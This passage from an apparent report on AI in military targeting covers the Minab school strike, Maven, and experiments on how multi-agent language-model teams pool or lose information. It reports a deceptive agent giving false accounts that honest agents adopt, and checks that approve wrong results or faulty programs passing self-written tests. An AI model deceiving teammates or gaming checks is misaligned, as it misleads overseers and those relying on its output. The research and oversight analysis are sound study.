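Outside bodies have assessed the strike without waiting for the report. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. It considered the school clearly identifiable and thought the failure to update the database went beyond negligence. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*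 also identifies serious failures of precaution in the preliminary findings, but cautions that intent and knowledge are notoriously hard to establish. As in Kunduz, much depends on whether one person knew enough to be reckless, so CNN's claim about the warnings also matters legally. According to *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries over US attack* (2026), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries.

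### The check Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven. According to a company description that Erfan quotes from Bloomberg, the software re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and flags inconsistencies and errors that human reviewers missed. By November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) was reporting that the company had made civilian protection a focus of its marketing.

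The change shows that Palantir considers such a check feasible and thinks its customers want it. It does not prove that Maven was at fault in February, since a company can improve a product that worked as specified. But it makes the company's earlier statement harder to defend, because officers who have a function for finding faulty intelligence will be even more inclined to rely on it, whatever the contract says about who is responsible for the data.

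The function could have saved the school only if it had access to the analyst's separate tool, recent imagery or public websites. A search of the target database alone would have found an entry that was old but consistent and did not mention a school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. This would probably have worked in Minab, where a play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017.

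Someone must also be required to respond to a flag. If commanders did bypass warnings about old data before the war, they could bypass the new function's warnings too. A stricter design would keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named officer had looked at a recent image and recorded a decision. That would slow the process, and commanders would be under pressure to switch off the requirement on the first day of a war.

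## Experiments on whether AI agents put together what each one knows

In Minab, one analyst had recorded that the building was a school, but the people who chose the targets never saw the note. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure in the laboratory since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups a task now known as a hidden profile. In this task, the facts that all members share favour a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that each member alone knows. Researchers now give such tasks to groups of language-model agents to test whether they combine what each one knows.

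### How shared facts mislead a group

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* contains a small example that works as well for three AI agents as for three people. They must decide whether a suspect is guilty, and there are five facts of equal weight. With invented details, it looks like this:

| Fact | Points to | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect owed the victim money | Guilt | Has it | Has it | Has it |
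| A neighbour saw him near the house | Guilt | Has it | Has it | Has it |
| His shoes do not match the footprints | Innocence | Has it | – | – |
| The fingerprints on the weapon are not his | Innocence | – | Has it | – |
| His phone was at his home all evening | Innocence | – | – | Has it |

Three agents all have the same two facts that point to guilt, and each also has a different private fact that points to innocence, so a vote produces a unanimous wrong verdict. Telling each other their verdicts makes matters worse, because each agent learns that two others agree with it, although all three are relying on the same two facts. If they list their evidence instead, they find three facts for innocence and two for guilt. They have to share all three private facts, because with only two of them the evidence is tied.

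Discussion alone does not make that likely. Suppose each of three agents has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact it has. A given shared fact will come up 87.5% of the time, because any of the three can mention it, but all three private facts will come up only 12.5% of the time. This happens even if no agent is biased or secretive.

People do badly at these tasks. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in 2012. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that they found hidden-profile groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact. Larger groups tended to talk longer and spend more of that time on shared facts. Most groups in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* chose the inferior option, even though the experimenters gave all members the same preferences and paid them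 according to the result.

### HiddenBench

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns the hidden profile into a test for language models called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents act as village leaders who must choose where to evacuate. They all know that West City lies across a bridge and has well-stocked hotels, that East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't, but nobody tells them that their information differs. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule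 out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

HiddenBench has 65 such tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three, adapted five from studies of people and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own. The difficulty of the reasoning therefore doesn't explain a group's failure.

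The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, running each task ten times. Discussion usually helped agents with divided facts. No model scored above 22% before it, and afterward the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average. Single agents with all the facts scored 80.7%.

Models that were larger or reasoned better alone were not reliably better at pooling facts. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with complete information. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in groups than alone. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion, and the GPT-5 versions did little better in groups than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-Mini.

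Li and colleagues also gave their own three tasks to 96 people in groups of four, who had 15 minutes to chat. The results are the share of participants who chose correctly:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 reasoned better than the people when it had all the facts, but its score fell 50 points when the facts were divided, while theirs fell 22. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents scored 88.9% on these three tasks, well above the people.

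Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents gained less from talking, as larger human groups tend to. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. But Li and colleagues tested most group sizes on only five to seven tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five, so the trend is rough. Accuracy also fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds of discussion to 13.3% after 20, but the difference is within the margin of error.

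The instructions may have made the agents look worse by limiting each message to one or two sentences, which discourages an agent from listing everything it knows. The agents still had room to mention every fact over 15 rounds, so the limit cannot explain the whole failure. The transcripts suggest another cause. Agents running weaker models quickly agreed on a town, while those running the best models said when a fact was new to them and asked what else the others knew. Reid and colleagues call the weaker agents' behaviour "deficient theory of mind", meaning that an agent makes wrong assumptions about what other agents know.

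### Getting the private facts out

Telling the agents to cooperate made almost no difference. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy on the three tasks to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it only to 46.7%.

Another remedy is to appoint a dissenter. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that human groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. With language models, the effect depends on the model. When Li and colleagues told one of four GPT-4.1 agents to dissent, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the same change cut accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Adding a dissenting agent as a standard precaution could therefore make a good team much worse.

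Changing the procedure worked better than changing the instructions. Li and colleagues compared four procedures on 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent's first message contains everything it has | 92.6% | 98.2% |

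In the third procedure, each agent gives one or two relevant facts per round and a reason why the leading answer may be wrong. Before voting, it summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain. The agent doesn't need to know that the others have different facts. In the last procedure, the software adds all of an agent's information to its first message, so the agent cannot leave anything out. The near-perfect results show that these agents could combine the facts once they had them, and that the problem was getting the agents to mention them.

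The gains are probably smaller than the table suggests, because its scores for ordinary discussion are oddly low. Across all 65 tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% in ordinary discussion, compared with 17.3% in the table, and GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the tasks for four agents. Either the 18 tasks were unusually hard or the two baselines measure different things. Compared with these higher scores, exchanging facts before deciding would still help GPT-4.1 a great deal, but would add less than 20 points for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

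Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, let a controller steer the discussion. After each message, every agent reports how likely it considers each answer. The controller combines these reports with measures of repetition and new evidence, and checks whether the group has become confident both early and on weak grounds. It then challenges the leading answer, asks a dissenting agent to explain its view, requests a fact no agent has mentioned, or calls on an agent that has said little. On tasks like those in HiddenBench, with 12 models, this method did better than fixed speaking orders, and sometimes better than groups in which every agent had all the evidence.

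Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee. They first measure, on practice discussions, how far the controller's choices fall short of the best available move. They then set a limit on this shortfall that later choices will stay within with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee covers their own score for how well a discussion is going, so a group can satisfy it and still answer wrongly. It also takes a lot of computation, because the software has to try every possible move to see how the agents would respond.

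### When a conclusion is not enough

Sending every fact to every agent defeats much of the purpose of dividing the work, so a designer may prefer agents to report only their conclusions. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, examine when that is safe. In their example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the company delivered. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that the order and delivery match. The agents can't determine whether they match by combining those reports in any way, but they can by exchanging the connector types.

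They then tested this on 60 orders that involved several specifications. Combining the agents' probabilities with the best available formula gave the right answer in 44 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60. Two of the three models had reported their probabilities perfectly, so information was lost even when the reports were accurate. In another task, three agents each read a separate sensor on one machine, and combining their probabilities was enough to recover the exact answer. Agents can therefore safely pass on just their conclusions when each agent's evidence bears on the answer separately, but not when the answer depends on considering two facts together, such as a gunship's aiming point and a no-strike list.

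A bare recommendation loses even more than a probability. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, prove this for a puzzle with two players, Alice and Bob. In a version with three signals, each signal *s* is either +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, Bob sees the second, and the probability that the right answer is "yes" is

*p* = 0.5 + 0.20*s*₁ + 0.15*s*₁*s*₂ + 0.10*s*₁*s*₂*s*₃.

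Suppose the signals are +1, −1 and +1. The exchange then goes as follows:

1. Alice knows only that *s*₁ favours "yes", because the other terms depend on Bob's signal. She puts the probability at 70%.
2. Bob's signal lowers it to 55%. Had his signal been +1, it would have risen to 85%. He recommends "yes" in both cases.
3. If Alice hears only "yes", she learns nothing about his signal and repeats her answer. If she hears "55%", she can work out his signal, add her own third one and arrive at 45%. The right answer is "no".

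With these weights, players who exchange only recommendations end up with the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

Language models do not automatically benefit from telling each other how confident they are. Shi and colleagues had pairs of agents solve a maze, giving each agent a different view of it. Stating confidence as a percentage was often no more useful than sharing moves alone, because the percentages did not match how often the agents were right. Correcting the percentages against a record of earlier results improved decisions for every model tested. An organisation can make this correction only if it has such a record, which is easy to collect for mazes and much harder for rare events.

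### Having the data and miscalculating

In HiddenBench, agents nearly always found the answer once they had the facts, but those tasks involve about a dozen sentences. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 computing problems in which each agent holds one part of the data. In the simplest, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. Others, such as computing a running total, need a chain of exchanges between neighbours. The hardest, such as sorting a list, may require every agent to hear from every other. Teams of 2 to 100 agents communicated by direct message, broadcast or shared files.

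Across 1,620 runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 agents gave the right answer 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B agents 16.9% and Qwen3-Next-80B agents 8.2%. DeepSeek's rate fell from 62.0% on the simplest problems to 11.7% on the hardest, and no agent in a team of 50 or more solved any of the hardest problems. The agents still organised themselves sensibly. When they had to find a maximum, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to the same agent without being told to.

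Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often acquire enough information but cannot integrate it. Their analysis of about 300 logs supports this only in part, because the most common failure was stopping too early. Half of the logged runs succeeded. In 37.2% of all the runs, some agents answered before they had heard from enough others. In one run with 100 agents, an agent that had heard from only 28 of them submitted 208 when the answer was 114. In 29.9% of all the runs, the agents ended with different answers, and in 28.6%, agents had received all the data and still miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

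Two findings matter for workflows with an orchestrator. A leader that emerged on its own improved results on simple problems but worsened them on the hardest, because it had to process too much data. Agents also carried out some kind of check in over 95% of runs, whether they succeeded or failed, so knowing that a check had taken place was almost no help in judging whether the answer was right.

Some of these miscalculations may have happened only because the agents had too little room to reason. Chu and Shen gave one Qwen3.5-27B agent a complete table of 1,024 entries in a compact code and asked it to look up a single entry. It was right in 22 of 25 cases. When they allowed it eight times as much text for reasoning, it was right in all 25.

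### What the orchestrator passes on

The agents in these experiments could mostly talk to one another, but in a workflow with an orchestrator and subagents, each subagent starts with whatever the orchestrator writes into its instructions. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests only this handover of information. A model receives a list of roles, such as a programmer and a reviewer, and a shuffled set of 7 to 13 pieces of information. It must give each role exactly what it needs. One piece is a distraction, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may look useful to the orchestrator but helps no subagent.

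Across 110 scenarios, 33 commercial models passed 17.2% of the time on average. GPT-5.5 came first with 62.0%, followed by two versions of GPT-5.6 with 42.7% and 35.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 did poorly for a model so good at programming. Models left out facts that several roles needed and confused which role owned which file. Some put an instruction where the subagent could not see it.

These pass rates understate how often the models chose correctly, because a single mistake fails the whole scenario. With four roles and ten pieces of information, a model makes 40 decisions about what to include. If the decisions were independent, a pass rate of 62.0% would mean that it got 98.8% of them right, and 17.2% would mean 95.7%. Sun and colleagues also count unnecessary information as an error, because it can distract a subagent and some of it could help the subagent cheat. Models included about two unnecessary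 items per scenario on average. But extra information seems less harmful than missing information, because a subagent can still find the fact it needs in too much text but may not know to look for one it never received.

Studies of complete workflows show what tends to go wrong afterwards. Cemri and Pan (2025) and their co-authors examined more than 1,600 records of agent teams built with seven popular software frameworks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, the resulting paper, calls its classification MAST. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists the shares:

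| Group of failures | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Drifting away from the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Missing or incomplete check (8.2%), check that approves a wrong result (9.1%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

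Agents that stepped outside their assigned role accounted for only about 1.5%, so confusion over roles was rare in these records. Checks that approved a wrong result were slightly more common than missing or incomplete checks. An added verifier would not have caught the wrongly approved results unless it looked at different evidence.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) points out that the classification's records come from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It proposes further types for agents that each keep a private context, including "delegation without integration", in which an agent hands out work and doesn't use what comes back, and "detection without consequence", in which an agent notices a problem and nothing changes. A third type covers reports that rely on corroboration nobody has checked.

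*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two such failures among agents forecasting the outcomes of prediction markets. In one, agents criticised each other's forecasts until a correct minority gave up its view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Each failure is a single case, but the second fits a familiar pattern in which a caveat is lost when work is handed from one agent to the next.

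### False reports and uncorrected records

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adds a false fact to the hidden profile, which otherwise contains only true ones. Five agents each see part of a story in which people move an object from place to place. Together, the agents have enough information to work out where it ends up. Before they communicate, more than three-quarters of their votes are "unknown". When all five are honest, a majority finds the right place in 72.5% of runs. When an agent that saw the final location gives a false account of it, the figure drops to 14.2%.

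Part of that drop may have been unavoidable, because the dishonest agent held key evidence and without it the others were sometimes right to say that they didn't know. A greater worry is that in roughly four runs out of ten, most of the honest agents settled on the false location. They adopted the false report more readily than its true counterpart, and it kept spreading among them after the dishonest agent had left the discussion. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made a wrong consensus less common but did not help the group find the truth.

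Grok-4.5 agents did best when everyone was honest and worst when one agent was deceptive. So a team that pools information well may be more vulnerable to a bad report, because pooling requires agents to believe one another. The deceptive agents in these experiments defended their stories throughout. An honestly mistaken agent might do less damage, since it could withdraw its report when others contradicted it.

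Agents can also answer a question correctly while their shared record still contains a false report. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents medical cases and disaster reports containing some false information. They scored the answer to the current question separately from the shared record that the agents left behind. If that record contains a false claim about the east side of a city, a question about the north side will not reveal it, and the claim will still be there when another agent needs to know about the east.

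On average, the agents answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but scored 43.1% for the accuracy of the record and identified the unreliable source 14.3% of the time. On one set of medical cases, GPT-5 answered 86.2% of the questions correctly but scored 33.2% for the accuracy of its record. When Wan and colleagues had models write broader treatment plans from records that still contained errors, 43% of the plans conflicted with those based on the correct record. Anyone who judges an agent team only by its answers will miss these errors until a later task depends on the record.

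Their remedy, ReGround, first compares the agents' private evidence to find conflicts and identify the less reliable source. It then checks each statement in the shared record against the remaining evidence before answering the question. This improved all three scores for each of the seven models tested and roughly quadrupled the rate at which they found the unreliable source. The main test had exactly one unreliable source, which makes the search easier than it would be in practice.

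### When dividing the work pays

When the material fits comfortably into one context, it is better to give one agent all the facts. This removes the hidden profile, since nothing is left to pool. According to *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using a team of agents often improves results on popular tests very little.

Giving all the data to one agent stops being a complete solution as the amount of data grows. Liu and colleagues gave one GPT-OSS-120B agent all the data that they otherwise divided among a team. On the simplest problems, the single agent succeeded 96.7% of the time with the data for two agents and 20.0% with the data for 100. Teams of the same model fell from 82.0% to 10.0%. The single agent did better at every size, but neither arrangement was usable at the largest. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the teams, because it required every member to produce the answer,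 while a real workflow needs it from only one agent.

Dividing work helps more clearly when one agent can ask another a precise question. Chu and Shen gave one agent a service manual and another the error code to look up. When the agent with the code spoke first, the other could send the one relevant entry, and both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, the message limit cut some of them off and the score fell to 74. Asking first also produced more correct answers than giving one reader the whole table of 1,024 entries (25 versus 22), but not once the reader had more room to reason. The method depends on the first agent sending the error code, which agents running Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, failed to do in 32 of 50 exchanges.

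An agent can ask a precise question only if it knows what it is missing. The error code makes that obvious, but agents in a hidden profile don't suspect that anything is missing. Subagents that search separate files for an item the orchestrator has named also know what they are missing. A group asked for its overall judgement is more like the agents in a hidden profile.

### The models and the tasks

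None of the models named in these experiments is among the strongest of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

| Experiment | Models |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 15 models, including GPT-4.1, several versions of GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-Next-80B |
| Sun and colleagues | 33 commercial models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
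| Yan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro, Grok-4.5 |
| Wan and colleagues | Seven GPT, Gemini and Qwen models, including GPT-5 |
| Chu and Shen | Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma-4-E4B |

Newer models would very probably make fewer of the arithmetic mistakes that Liu and colleagues recorded. Whether they would bring out more private facts is harder to predict without running the same tests on them. In HiddenBench, models that reasoned better individually did not reliably pool information better, and both versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 at instructing subagents. But Gemini-2.5-Pro had already closed much of the gap in 2025. Yan and colleagues also ran their models with little or no reasoning, so their results understate what those models can do.

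In most of these experiments, every agent in a team ran the same model. Reid and colleagues warn that such agents tend to fail on the same inputs, which would give a team a common-mode error from the start. A team of different models might do better, but its agents could also misunderstand each other more often.

The tasks are small, text-only, and non-military. The agents receive each observation as a clear sentence, so they don't have to interpret a blurred image or a garbled radio message. Each task has one known right answer, and an agent loses nothing by interrupting. The agents usually have no deadline and no superior who wants a particular answer.

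HiddenBench also deliberately uses shared facts that point to the wrong answer, and it excludes candidate tasks that an agent could solve alone. In ordinary work, the facts that everyone has often point to the right answer, and then a team that neglects its private facts will still succeed. The 30.1% therefore measures how often agents reach the right answer when their shared facts are misleading, and no one has yet measured how often that situation occurs in real work.

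## Which accident patterns a military agent workflow would repeat

None of the agent teams in the experiments had a military task, but the US armed forces are now building some that do. This section covers which features of the four accidents would recur in those teams.

### The Pentagon's agent projects

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force. His strategy memo, issued by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set up seven projects, two of which concern agents. Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Enterprise Agents is to work out how to build agents for the department's everyday business. Hegseth wanted each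 project's first users to give an initial demonstration within six months.

The Department of War launched Agent Network in late June. In *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials said the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own. The project builds on work by Palantir and by Lumbra, a newer company that makes AI orchestration software. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are listed as partners, but Central Command, which struck Minab, is not.

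Army Cyber Command has described the clearest division of roles. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), one of its task forces has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, some working as network analysts.

Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command already uses the Maven Smart System. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assessed the available forces and gave the commander options. Klare writes that after an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

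Maven may not have been an agent workflow when the war with Iran began. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helped staff work with Maven's other parts and did not itself recommend targets. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that also lists "target identification" among Claude's uses. If Defense One is right, the Minab strike reveals little about how teams of agents behave.

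Targeting staffs already divide their work in a way that would suit agents. In Defense One's outline, the commander asks for options, and an intelligence staff builds a database of possible targets and a no-strike list. A "weaponeer" then matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences. Another staff turns the result into a plan, and yet another turns the plan into orders. A designer could give every job except the commander's to an agent, though nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon has done so.

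Much else is secret. Hegseth's memo has a classified annex, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, says the degree of human oversight over AI functions in the Iran campaign "remains unclear". Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed its July deadline for demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status. The second claim is slightly too strong, because the department announced a launch in June, but that announcement was not a demonstration. *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that the office leading Agent Network changed its name in November but kept the same mission. That month, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask about AI targeting. A forecast therefore has to assume that military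 workflows resemble commercial ones.

### A correction in another database

In Minab, an analyst had recorded the change at the school in a tool that wasn't linked to the target database. An agent can miss a record for the same reason, but connecting an agent to ten databases is easier than getting a busy officer to consult ten. Hegseth's memo also promotes this kind of access. It gave each part of the department 30 days to deliver a catalogue of its data, extended the order to intelligence data, and required anyone refusing a data request from the chief AI office to justify the refusal within seven days.

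This pattern is less likely to recur if the workflow always includes a search for contrary evidence about each target. Otherwise agents may not look for it, because agents in the hidden-profile experiments rarely asked for facts they did not know were missing.

An agent may also find the correction and still not change its decision. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, studied agents that propose software operations, such as deleting files or changing who has access to a system. They let the agents reconsider 192 unsafe proposals after seeing more data. 92% of the proposals were still unsafe when the data came from the same outdated source, compared with 70% when it came from an independent source, which was usually current. These agents ran on small models, and stronger ones would probably do better. Even so, a workflow that retrieves the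 analyst's note needs a rule about what happens next.

### A duty that each role leaves to another

Aboard the AWACS in 1994, controllers and surveillance staff each thought the other group was responsible for helicopters the crew had lost track of. This kind of misunderstanding is less likely among agents with a single designer than among officers whose practice has drifted for three years. An agent's duties are in its written instructions, so a developer can read a whole team's instructions in one sitting and look for duties that no agent has been given.

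Instructions can still have gaps when an orchestrator writes them. Sun and colleagues found that models often failed to pass the task's shared background to roles that needed it. In nine of the ten team layouts they tested, reviewers lacked this background more often than the agents whose work they reviewed. A reviewer without it can check that work is internally consistent, but may not notice that it answers the wrong question.

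The boundary between software and staff is more worrying, and the pattern is likely to recur there. Some of Central Command's staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, which Palantir did not consider its job. Agent Network involves two named contractors, the suppliers of its models, the chief AI office and several commands. In its January announcement, the Department of War promised each project "a single accountable leader", which should help. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that President Trump's June memorandum on AI and national security made assurance, the work of keeping AI reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. The memorandum named no office to do that work and directed no money to it. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official outside the Agent Network programme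 called keeping track of every agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

### A tentative label that hardens

Within about a minute, the crew of the Vincennes went from calling an aircraft a "possible" F-14 to calling it an F-14. Agents are likely to repeat this pattern because they usually hand over their work as summaries, which can easily drop a qualifier. It has already appeared among agents that forecast prediction markets.

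Stored records can make the problem last longer. *Viva La Vida* (2026) examines agents that search for proofs of open mathematical problems. Other models judge each attempt, and the system stores their criticism for later use. Some verdicts were wrong, and the stored errors misled later attempts even though no attacker had planted them. Open problems have no answer key, so nothing exposed the errors. A wrong entry on a target list can go unnoticed in the same way until someone checks the building again.

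Maven can turn damage reports into new target lists, which could have a similar effect. If an outdated entry describes a workshop as a weapons depot and the damage report repeats the description, the next list could appear to have two sources for the label. No one has reported such a case, but checking for it would be simple if each label carried a record of its origin.

Software can carry a qualifier unchanged, which is an advantage over a radio net. A designer can keep the word "possible" in a separate field that agents cannot edit, and block any target until a named person clears that field. The field would have to record what the evidence supports, since models' stated confidence is often inaccurate.

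### A lost common reference

The Vincennes crew may have mixed up two aircraft because the system reused a track number. In Kunduz, the correct coordinates first led the gunship's sensors to an empty field. Errors like these are less likely within an agent workflow because software can copy an identifier exactly from one step to the next.

The risk returns when a model has to explain in words which item belongs to whom. In one layout that Sun and colleagues tested, one group of agents writes a plan and another writes the solution. The models often told the agents responsible for one file to hand over the other, with error rates of about 24% and 27% for the two instructions. The rates were below 8% in a variant of that layout, so the arrangement of roles affects them considerably.

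Zheng and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact proposal, the object it concerns and the version of the evidence behind it, so that the approval lapses if any of these changes. Under this rule, an approval for track 4474 would have ended when the number was reassigned to another aircraft.

It is unknown whether agents would make errors when matching an identifier to a real building. The Kunduz crew had the right coordinates but chose the wrong building on their screens. An agent that identifies buildings from images would face the same task, which the text-only experiments did not test.

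### A check that relies on an earlier check

A military agent workflow is likely to repeat the pattern in which later checks start from an earlier error. In 1994, the second F-15 pilot looked at the helicopters after the first had already called them Hinds. In Minab, several reviews may have started from the same false entry. This pattern has the best experimental support.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains how a faulty program can pass its tests. An agent misunderstands what the program should do, then bases both the program and its tests on that misunderstanding. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not adopt the first one's interpretation, which it could do by reading the first agent's code or reasoning. Two agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistake even if they never see each other's work.

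In an invented example, a command has a list of 1,000 proposed targets, of which 20 are wrong. Every target goes through three checks, each of which misses one wrong target in ten. If the misses are independent, an average of 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02 wrong targets get through, or one for every 50 such lists. If all three checks read the same record and always miss the same targets, the average is 20 × 0.1 = 2 per list. Testing each check separately would show the same 10% miss rate in both cases.

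Most real arrangements lie between these extremes. Let *s* be the chance that the shared record hides an error from all three checks, and *r* the chance that a check independently misses an error that the record does not hide. Each check's total miss rate stays at 10%, so *s* + (1 − *s*)*r* = 0.1. The expected number of wrong targets after three checks is 20 × [*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*³]. The table also shows the effect of adding a fourth check with the same miss rate.

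| Share of each check's misses caused by the shared record | Three checks | Fourth check on the same record | Fourth check on a separate source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| One tenth | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Half | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| All | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

Even if the shared record causes only a tenth of the misses, about ten times as many wrong targets get through as with independent checks. A fourth check on that record hardly helps. The example also overstates how well checks of the Minab type work, because a reviewer who reads only the record will almost always miss an old entry that is consistent but false.

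Zheng and colleagues measured a similar effect. They deliberately introduced faults such as outdated data, and let an action proceed only if two checks both approved it. These are the shares of unsafe proposals that passed:

| | Same model twice | Two different models |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks use the same source | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| One check uses an independent source | 33.3% | 22.9% |

A single check by the first model on the shared source approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals, so having that model check again barely helped. Changing the source lowered the approval rate by about 41 percentage points, compared with about 11 for changing the model. When every source was outdated, the best combination still approved 41% of unsafe proposals.

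The percentages would not carry over to a military system, because the checkers were very small models and the experimenters chose how often faults occurred. An independent source also helps only if the checker can interpret it. In another test, on financial tables, the independent source did not help. One model rejected every answer, and the other approved slightly more wrong answers when it had the correct table.

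### An integrating role that hears and does not act

In 1994, the Airborne Command Element officer heard the F-15 pilots name their targets and said nothing, which allowed the attack to continue. An orchestrator can also receive a warning and carry on. But this pattern is less likely to recur if the software holds an action by default until someone approves it.

A cautious default can delay or block work. Zheng and colleagues' most cautious useful procedure let only 0.8% of cases end in an unsafe action, but it referred 56% of cases to a person. The system in *Viva La Vida* required its critics to be unanimous and treated a technical error as a rejection, so one malfunctioning critic could block a valid proof. A headquarters that wants options within seconds will be tempted to relax such rules. In his memo, Hegseth told officials to eliminate "blockers", including those in testing and certification,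 and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Officials have not explained what happens with the Pentagon's own agents when a warning appears and nobody responds. They do say that commanders will make every targeting decision. If so, a person will still have the integrating role, but may approve an option without examining it.

### A stop message slower than the action

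The gunship over Kunduz kept firing for about 19 minutes after the hospital's first warning reached American officials. Such a delay could be more dangerous with AI agents, which can complete many actions while a person is still reading the warning.

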